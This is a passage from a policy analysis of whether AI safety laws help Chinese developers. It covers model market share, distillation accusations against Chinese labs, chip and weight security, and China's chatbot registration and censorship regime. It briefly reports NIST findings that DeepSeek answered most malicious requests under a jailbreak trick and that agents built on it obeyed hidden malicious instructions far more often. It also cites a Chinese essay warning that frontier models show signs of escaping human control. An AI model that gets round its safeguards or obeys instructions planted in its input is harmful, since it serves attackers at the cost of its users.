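The case is weakest in linking these costs to Chinese gains. Wooster cites a RAND study which found that the Chinese share of the world market for language models rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. The largest gains were in developing countries, most of which have no such law. A good, cheap new model explains the jump much better than European regulation does.

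ITIF does have a point about enforcement. An American company with billions in European sales has to answer the Commission's letters, while a Chinese company that gives its weights away can probably ignore them with little consequence. If that continues, the AI Act will in practice constrain the American company more, even though the same rules apply to both.

### The same duties for imported models

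One remedy is to hold imported models to the same rules as domestic ones. The EU already does something similar with its carbon border charge, which makes importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay for the carbon that foreign producers emitted, so that those producers gain nothing from weaker climate laws in their own countries. For AI, a country could charge for the safety work that a foreign developer skipped, or ban sales of the model until that work was done.

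A charge alone would change very little. Suppose it recovered $25 million a year, Alexander's allowance for testing, from a single DeepSeek model that handles 100 trillion tokens a week. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The charge would come to about half a cent per million tokens, while DeepSeek's listed price for V4 Pro in spring 2026 was $3.48 per million tokens of output. A carbon charge gives producers a reason to pollute less, but half a cent would give DeepSeek little reason to test. The useful part of the remedy is therefore the requirement that someone test the model before selling it.

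The rules are harder to enforce on models whose weights anyone can download. Steel arrives at a port in measurable quantities, with a named importer who can pay, whereas thousands of people can copy a model file within hours of its release. The Commission's strongest power is also weaker against such files. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can order Alibaba to stop offering a service in Europe, and it could have a model's weights taken down from a public site, but the copies people had already made would keep working.

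Downloaders can also change the model. DeepSeek acknowledges that the safeguards in its own service do not come with the weights, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Testing the service would therefore reveal little about what a downloader can do.

The remedy could still reach most business customers, because the largest open models are hard to run. Even if each of Qwen3.8's 2.4 trillion parameters took up only four bits, the weights would fill 1.2 terabytes, the combined memory of fifteen H100 chips. Most companies would rather pay a cloud provider than assemble that much hardware, and a law could forbid cloud providers to sell access to a very capable model that nobody has tested. Because the weights are open, a government or a host can test these models without the developer's consent. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on cloud-based Nvidia chips.

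Such a law would let Chinese and American models compete on more equal terms. It would do much less to reduce catastrophic risk, because an attacker can rent ordinary chips and load the weights privately, avoiding any host that checks.

### How much customers use Chinese models

OpenRouter, an American service that passes software developers' requests on to many companies' models, handled 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) reports that the seven Chinese models in OpenRouter's top ten accounted for 65.8 percent of that total, and the three American ones for 7.3 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled 100 trillion tokens.

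That ninefold ratio leaves out the models below the top ten, which handled the other 27 percent. If all of those were American, the Chinese lead would be slightly under two to one. More importantly, OpenRouter does not count requests sent directly to a developer, use through the large cloud platforms, or consumer apps such as ChatGPT. It also does not count the models, many of them Chinese, that companies run on their own machines. The data are useful for spotting a trend among developers who like to compare models, but they do not measure the world market.

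Token counts are also a poor guide to spending. In the week of 16 to 22 November, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled about nine times as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In writing and changing code, one of the platform's biggest spending categories, Opus received 22 percent of spending and the DeepSeek model 5.2 percent, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second in that category with 10.1 percent, so Chinese models do win some expensive work.

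It is also unclear how many of these customers left an American model. OpenRouter's total traffic was 6.18 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025. A year later, the three American models in the top ten alone handled 18 trillion. American use of the platform has grown at least roughly threefold while the American share has fallen sharply, which means much of the Chinese gain is work that nobody was giving to AI a year earlier. An American company still loses something when a rival wins new business, but that is different from losing existing customers.

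Downloads are harder to interpret. The 41 percent Chinese share on Hugging Face leaves out the closed American models, and older figures have similar problems. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, but a percentage rise depends heavily on the starting number. Download counts also don't measure use, since one download can serve a whole company for a year or a student for an afternoon.

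Good figures on business adoption don't seem to exist yet. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as Siemens, which has built Alibaba's Qwen into its software for managing industrial products. Surveys might also miss a good deal of use. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports regulators' concern that some companies use Chinese AI without knowing it, because it sits inside other open-source software.

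### Why customers switch

Price is the reason companies give most readily for switching to Chinese models. The American startup Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95 percent when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92 percent with an earlier DeepSeek model, according to 虎嗅网. These are success stories, and companies that regretted switching have less reason to publicize it.

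Much of the saving probably comes from choosing a weaker model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53 percent less to 41 percent more, depending on the task. Lindy might have made much of the same saving with a small American model. In September 2025, NIST found an American model that did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less, so the price advantage is recent and could reverse.

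Performance mostly favours developers outside China. At the end of November 2026 the ten highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index were all from outside China, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was eleventh. 第一财经's *DeepSeek调用量连续三周全球第一* (2026) describes how companies therefore keep the best American models for valuable or risky tasks and use Chinese models for the large amount of routine work where price matters more.

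Open-weight models became more attractive in June 2026, when the American government's restrictions took Anthropic's best models offline. European companies learned that a foreign government could cut off a tool they depended on, and President Macron of France complained about it at that month's G7 meeting. Nobody can switch off weights that a company runs on its own hardware. The episode is the best evidence that government action can push customers towards Chinese models, and it ought to worry supporters of any mandate that lets officials suddenly withdraw a model. But the restrictions were export controls, and a duty to publish a safety plan would not have taken the models offline. Nobody has counted how many companies switched because of the restrictions.

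American models' safeguards could also push customers toward Chinese models, since refusals might annoy legitimate users such as security researchers. NIST found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8 percent for American models. Weaker safeguards make DeepSeek attractive to criminals, but it is less clear that ordinary businesses want them. Agents built on the same model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed, which is a good reason for a company not to switch. American developers had built in refusals before SB 53 took effect, so customers who left because of refusals would not have left because of a mandate.

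The mandates cost too little to explain much of any shift to Chinese suppliers. If a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue passed on the pessimistic estimate of $250 million in compliance costs, its prices would rise by 1.25 percent. Few customers would switch because of that increase when switching could already save them 90 percent.

The timing does not suggest that the laws caused the shift either. Judging by the weekly counts, Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter around the start of May 2026. By then SB 53 had been in force for four months, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone and RAISE had not taken effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro had just come out, and new releases do move this traffic. Traffic to V4.1-Flash-1017 grew by 801 percent in the week after its release.

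None of this isolates the effect of a mandate. A researcher could estimate that effect by comparing Chinese models' share of use in Europe and in similar countries elsewhere, before and after the Commission gained its powers in August 2026, while allowing for new releases and price cuts. OpenRouter's weekly rankings can't provide this comparison because they combine customers from all countries.

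## Whether slower American progress also slows China

Slower American progress would almost certainly slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they learn a good deal from American models and would learn it later if the models came later. Arguments that safety mandates help China usually assume instead that Chinese developers would carry on at full speed while American developers waited, which means a Chinese slowdown of zero in the accounting identity. Duties to protect models and chips could also slow Chinese developers, although existing laws do little of this. There is much less reason to expect China to slow down voluntarily because the United States did.

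### How Chinese developers learn from American ones

Followers learn partly by seeing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The same essay describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. Followers also pick up methods from papers and from researchers who change employers. Even a developer that understood a new American model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own.

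Besides borrowing ideas, a developer that is behind can use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice problems, remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Companies routinely do all this with their own models, but the large American developers forbid customers to use their models this way to build competing ones.

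Distillation works less well for skills a model has to learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts at problems, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that a model trained by distillation learns its teacher's answers but not how the teacher recovers from mistakes, a skill that matters most on long tasks.

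### The accusations of 2026

In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign using almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, collects the figures. The last column of the table uses Lambert's assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

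| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of example answers to train an open model called Olmo 3. By that standard, the amounts attributed to MiniMax and Alibaba are large, but DeepSeek's is so small that Lambert expected it to barely affect the company's next model. The counts come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them. They leave out any copying that Anthropic missed or that involved other companies' models.

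The American government has made similar accusations. In April a White House memorandum said that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to CNAS. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their development strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, but offered no hard evidence that the company was involved, according to Johnson (2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

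Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked in reply to Kratsios that, if the accusation were true, Moonshot deserved a Guinness record for speed, because K3 came out about two weeks after Fable's release on 1 July (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the idea that Moonshot added some Fable data late in training, or that it had been copying older Claude models since 2025, as the agencies also allege.

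*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, attributes K3 to design changes Moonshot published that made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also noted the lack of evidence for distillation. But a company can invent a better design and still train the model partly on the answers of another company's model.

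China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry is right about American companies. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on answers from Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic alleges fraud.

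The agencies' advisory deserves some caution because its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Several Chinese companies plausibly distilled American models on a large scale, but the public evidence does not show that distillation is the core of what they do.

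### How much distillation adds

Epoch AI offers the most useful estimate, a guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by "several times" without closing it. The evidence is patchy. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained using the larger R1 scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, against 97 for R1, but 62 percent on advanced science questions, against 72. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 percent on the science questions. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models while using a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one of several reasons.

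Suppose distillation reduces a tenfold American advantage to an effective threefold one, and that this remaining advantage accounts for today's lead of about five months. A tenfold advantage is roughly three times three, so without distillation the lead would eventually be about twice as long, or ten months. This rough calculation rests on a guess and ignores every other kind of copying, so it gives only an idea of scale.

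Lambert would probably find five months too high. He doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese models' abilities, or that its effect on the lead is easy to measure. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good start before reinforcement learning, which produces the big gains. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model could learn to reason without such a start, though less efficiently. If American models became unavailable, Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay theirs.

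CNAS thinks distillation matters more, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly put so much effort into something that didn't help them. But distillation can be worth the effort without being essential. The Zyphra researcher says companies use it because it costs far less than hiring experts and gives much of the same quality. CNAS says the dispute is hard to settle because a proper test would involve training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

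### Why pass-through is neither zero nor complete

When American progress nearly stopped in 2023 and early 2024, Chinese progress clearly slowed far less, if at all. The best American score on Epoch's index barely rose in that period. Chinese developers trailed by about 26 points in September 2023, according to SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's chart, but one of their models passed GPT-4 the following May. If they had learned everything from American developers, the near-pause would have stopped them too.

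That episode probably understates how much an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers today, because at the time they still had a large stock of American work to learn from. A developer that is only five months behind has less to learn from. If the Americans paused, it could keep up its pace for a while, but would then have to work out the next advances itself, which requires many more failed experiments. A single short delay should therefore slow Chinese developers only a little, while a long slowdown should slow them more.

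Recent evidence suggests that Chinese AI progress depends at least partly on American progress. American progress sped up greatly in late 2024, and Chinese progress sped up with it, so China's lag in months stayed fairly steady. If Chinese developers had learned nothing from the Americans, they should have fallen further behind. But better chips and more money could have sped up both countries at once, which weakens this evidence.

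No one knows precisely how much of an American slowdown would carry over to China, or even whether the share is closer to one quarter or three quarters. If a mandate slowed American developers by two months and a quarter of that delay carried over, they would lose a month and a half relative to Chinese developers. If three quarters carried over, they would lose half a month.

Rules that delay a model's release, rather than the research behind it, may even widen the true American lead. A month's release delay barely slows American research, but Chinese developers have to wait a month longer to distil the new model. Chinese companies follow releases closely. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

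This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes a common prediction that delayed or limited American releases would soon end Chinese distillation. But Anthropic warned in September 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking, though the first version of Mythos had been available only through a restricted programme (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Z.ai could still learn from other American models, and it has good researchers.

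Stopping distillation would also change how an American slowdown affects the American lead. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model to show that a large enough penalty deters distillation completely if a company can detect it reliably. Companies cannot reliably detect campaigns that use thousands of accounts. If they could, and penalties stopped distillation, the American lead would grow and Chinese developers would depend less on new American models. A month of American delay would then slow Chinese developers less and shrink the lead more, although the lead would be larger to begin with.

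### Securing models and chips

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, with no need to imitate it. If a Chinese developer stole the best unreleased American model and had enough chips to run it, the American lead would disappear until the Americans built something better.

Preventing even an unlikely theft can therefore preserve more of a developer's lead than compliance takes away. On the pessimistic estimate that compliance costs $250 million a year, set against a $10 billion research budget, the present laws shorten a developer's lead by four to eight days a year. If a theft would wipe out a five-month lead, or about 150 days, a security duty that lowered the yearly chance of such a theft by five percentage points would save seven or eight days a year on average. That would roughly offset the days lost to compliance, and a larger reduction in risk would produce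 a net gain.

Existing laws probably don't reduce the risk by that much. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, but the law only makes companies describe their security. The leading American companies already spend heavily on protecting weights for commercial reasons, so the law may add little. Its effect would also be hard to measure, because a theft that doesn't happen leaves no record and companies keep the details of their security secret.

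Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation either, since distillation requires only the model's answers. A mandate that improved monitoring of suspicious customers might protect the American lead more than one that improved data-centre security.

Location checks on chips could have a much larger effect. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but only ten times as much if it continued. On the rough scale above, that threefold difference would add about five months to the American lead once the new chips made up most of each country's supply. Advocates of AI safety want these checks to help monitor a future international pause, but the checks would also help catch smugglers now.

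None of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act requires such location checks, so their benefit would depend on a future law. The checks would also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A processor can be in a Malaysian data centre, just as its owner says, while the customer using it is in Hangzhou. The November 2026 rule on rented chips addresses that problem by requiring licences instead.

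### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI development while keeping export controls, and Chinese commentators paid most attention to the export controls. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complains that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiao Qian, of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

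The official reaction is less clear than Stan's headline suggests. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, but the ministry did not mention the Cold War in that remark. The remark also closely resembles the ministry's 9 September statement about distillation, made three days before the essay appeared, so the ministry may not have been responding to Amodei.

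Commenting on the talk of slowing down, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In these remarks he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The industry analyst Ma Jihua told the same newspaper, the state-run Global Times, that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going.

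However, Chinese concern about the technology itself seems to be growing. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, but officials who wanted to slow down could now cite the party's journal.

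The commerce ministry confirmed in September that the American and Chinese heads of state had agreed to an official dialogue on AI. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use it to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Neither of these modest aims would slow a Chinese developer by itself.

### Whether China would return or exploit restraint

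Alexander argues that American safety rules could strengthen Chinese advocates of safety. China is also debating whether it can be cautious while racing the United States, and American caution would weaken the argument that it can't. This effect is plausible, but nobody has shown it happening. China introduced its own testing rules in 2023, before any of the American laws existed, so its government had other reasons to regulate. The reactions to Amodei suggest that Chinese observers are unlikely to see American restraint as friendly if it comes with tighter chip controls. They might respond better to a testing law alone than to Amodei's package, but it would attract less notice.

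The opposing view is that Beijing would take advantage of American restraint. Amodei shares this worry, and told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well. China might carry on without slowing in return, though its developers would still lose some speed because they would have less American work to copy. Or it might speed up, for example by directing more money to its developers, and the American lead would then shrink faster than it would from the American delay alone. Chinese developers already compete intensely and are short of chips, so they probably can't speed up much in the near term.

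Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a small lead makes an agreement more attractive. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, since each has a good chance of dying. By this reasoning, a mandate that narrowed the American lead could bring a deal closer.

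The argument has an acknowledged exception. If AI speeds up its own development, each step ahead is worth more than the one before, so the leading country has more reason to keep going. The argument also depends on a deal that both sides can trust. Without one, two countries at the same level will both develop AI as fast as they can, which is what Amodei fears from a close race. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory and mutual inspection, modelled on the New START nuclear weapons treaty, and they think large AI data centres would be conspicuous enough to inspect. When they wrote, the most capable models seemed certain to need enormous data centres. The cheaper such models become to train, the harder it will be for either country to check that the other has slowed down.

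## What Chinese AI law requires and costs

Chinese developers already face binding AI rules at home. For a chatbot's first public launch, these rules are stricter than any in California, New York or the European Union, because officials test the chatbot and the company can't release it until they are satisfied. The tests mostly cover political and other forbidden content, and they delay launches in China without stopping research. Chinese developers still came within about five months of the most advanced American models under these rules. Their progress is good evidence that AI can advance quickly under heavy regulation, but weak evidence about rules that would slow research itself.

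### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

The first rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see next in apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), companies had to promote "positive energy", a demand too vague to enforce, and let users turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also created a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Companies had to file details of an algorithm within ten working days after launching the service.

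Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they required companies to label generated content, respect people's rights to their own likeness and avoid harming the "nation's image".

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. They would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could do. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that all training data would also have had to comply with China's information controls. That would have set Chinese companies back by months, because early Chinese models built on foreign ones that had been trained on Reddit and Wikipedia. Chinese scholars objected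 in print, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

The final text, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. Developers now have to take "effective measures" to make training data more accurate, but they don't have to guarantee its accuracy. Article 4 still requires them to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism.

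Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and hidden data in the file. Two months later, a national standard set numerical requirements under the Interim Measures. The standard is formally only recommended, but it was written to support registration, so a company with a public chatbot can hardly ignore it.

China's 2026 rules cover more everyday uses of AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a general clause on monitoring AI risks. Draft rules from December 2025 would forbid companies from designing companion chatbots to replace human companionship. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that companion services now need a security assessment once they reach certain sizes, such as one million registered users. In April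 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on digital avatars.

China still has no single national AI law, and its government put off plans for one after ChatGPT showed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin reports Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, found no timetable.

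### Registering one chatbot

A Shanghai startup that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must start preparing for registration before it trains the model. Under the national standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the startup must sample every source of training data and can't use a source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". A source can be a whole website, so the startup can't use any of a large foreign forum if 6 percent of the sample is forbidden content. The startup samples each source again after downloading it, then filters everything that is left. Finally, it checks at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, by hand, and 96 percent must be acceptable.

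The standard lists 31 risks that the chatbot's answers must avoid. Eight are violations of socialist values, ranging from inciting subversion to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and twelve are violations of commercial rules or of other people's rights, such as copyright and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The startup then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers must contain none of the risks. The startup needs only a small margin above 90 percent, because a chatbot that answers acceptably 92 percent of the time will pass a random draw of 1,000 questions about 99 times in 100.

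A separate test measures refusals. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of plainly forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the chatbot can't pass by refusing everything political and has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

After finishing its own tests, the startup applies to the CAC. Bit Wise describes the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The startup first files its algorithm in the old registry, which is largely a formality. The second filing is much harder. The startup submits its safety assessment, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions, and gives the CAC's provincial office accounts to try out the chatbot before launch.

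Officials, or agencies working for them, put their own questions to the chatbot. Euronews (2024) reported that some were about President Xi Jinping. If the officials don't like the answers, the startup adjusts the model and tries again until the officials accept them. The provincial office then sends the application to the CAC's headquarters for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Once approved, the startup can launch the chatbot and must display its registration number.

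A company can probably prepare for the published pass mark much more easily than for an official's unstated preferences. One company told the Financial Times in 2024 that it had failed the first time without learning why and had to ask its competitors for advice. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," it said, in a passage that Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces.

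Scholars disagree about whether this procedure amounts to a licence. The Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, wrote that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied, which made registration work like a licence. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also calls it a de facto licensing regime. For a new public chatbot, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Zhang's description fits companies that build apps on someone else's registered model, because they only have to register with a local office.

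After the launch, the startup must employ people to monitor the service. It must also repeat its own safety assessment after every important update, revise its blocked keywords every week and report illegal content to the authorities. The CAC can take unregistered services offline, and app stores check whether a service has complied before they list it. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC made several companies tighten their filters for politically sensitive content.

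### Research and weights released abroad

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, use it to write code and run experiments, and start on its successor without registering anything. Chinese law delays release but not training or internal use. California's SB 53 is much lighter, but it does require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of models that only their own staff use.

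The exemption probably also covers a developer that publishes a model's weights for foreigners and offers no service in China. A bank in Frankfurt that runs the weights on its own computers is not serving the Chinese public. A company in Shenzhen that puts the same weights into a public chatbot has to register the chatbot, since according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, registration covers models a company has adapted or deployed itself. European law instead holds the original developer responsible in most such cases. This gap in Chinese law matters for catastrophic risk because a Chinese developer could publish a dangerous model worldwide without first asking the CAC.

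In practice the leading developers also serve Chinese customers, so they have good reason to make a model acceptable in China before they publish it. Some of the censorship then remains in the published model. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots on the companies' own services, using accounts set to New York. All three kept to Beijing's official line on China's political system. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes the models that developers upload to Hugging Face as less censored than the same companies' Chinese platforms, presumably because a downloaded model comes without the service's keyword filters.

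Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for approval in China. If so, slow registration would hardly affect the American lead as it is usually measured, because researchers test models that are publicly available in any country.

### Delays and departures

Baidu's ERNIE Bot is the best-known case of delay. Baidu began testing it with invited users on 16 March 2023, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*, and opened it to everyone five and a half months later, on 31 August, according to TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* (2023).

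Registration can't have caused all of the delay. The Interim Measures had been in force for only 16 days when ERNIE Bot opened, and Baidu was in the first group of companies to get permission (TechNode (2023)). Baidu spent most of the delay waiting for the government to decide on the rules. It could also improve the chatbot in those months, and might not have opened it to everyone in March anyway. The case shows that uncertainty about future rules can delay a launch as much as the rules themselves.

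Sheehan says that some companies looked at the requirements and left generative AI for industrial uses of AI, but does not say how many. Other companies have left for different reasons. Caixin Global (2025) reports that 01.AI, once a promising developer of large models, turned to applications for fields such as healthcare and gaming because research on large models was expensive and DeepSeek had upset the market. Attributing every departure to regulation would therefore overstate its effect.

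Registration has not kept the number of services small. The CAC had registered 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 at the end of 2025, and AppInChina counts 988 on 30 June 2026. Another 598 apps built on registered models had gone through the lighter local procedure by the end of June. The table's figures for early 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its February count.

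| Period | Newly registered services | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 36 |
| May and June 2026 | 120 | 60 |

These figures don't measure how long a company waits for approval. The CAC could approve 60 services a month even if each one waited half a year. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications. The CAC publishes a list of successful applications but not of failed ones, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for current approval times. The best first-hand accounts, from 2023 and 2024, describe a wait of months.

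The wait is probably shorter now for an established developer releasing a new version of an existing model. Officials have more experience, and the national standard calls for the company to do its own assessment after an important update. A new company with its first chatbot still has to go through the full process, so the rules may protect large companies from smaller competitors.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the monetary cost. When Zhipu, now Z.ai, prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong, it told investors that at least six sets of AI rules placed a heavy burden on it, according to The Star. A small industry has also grown up to prepare chatbots for the official test, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. The CAC has at times demanded much more than the standard's minimum of 2,000 test questions. Axios' *Censorship slows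 China's AI advances* (2024) relayed a report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000.

Writing 70,000 questions is a lot of work for a startup, but a few dozen employees can handle it, and a developer that trains frontier models already spends far more on computing. The months of lost sales in China probably cost most companies more.

### How censorship affects the models

Censorship makes Chinese models worse at answering political questions. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, ERNIE Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8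 percent of the time.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were completely wrong. DeepSeek's model did worst, getting about 22 percent completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

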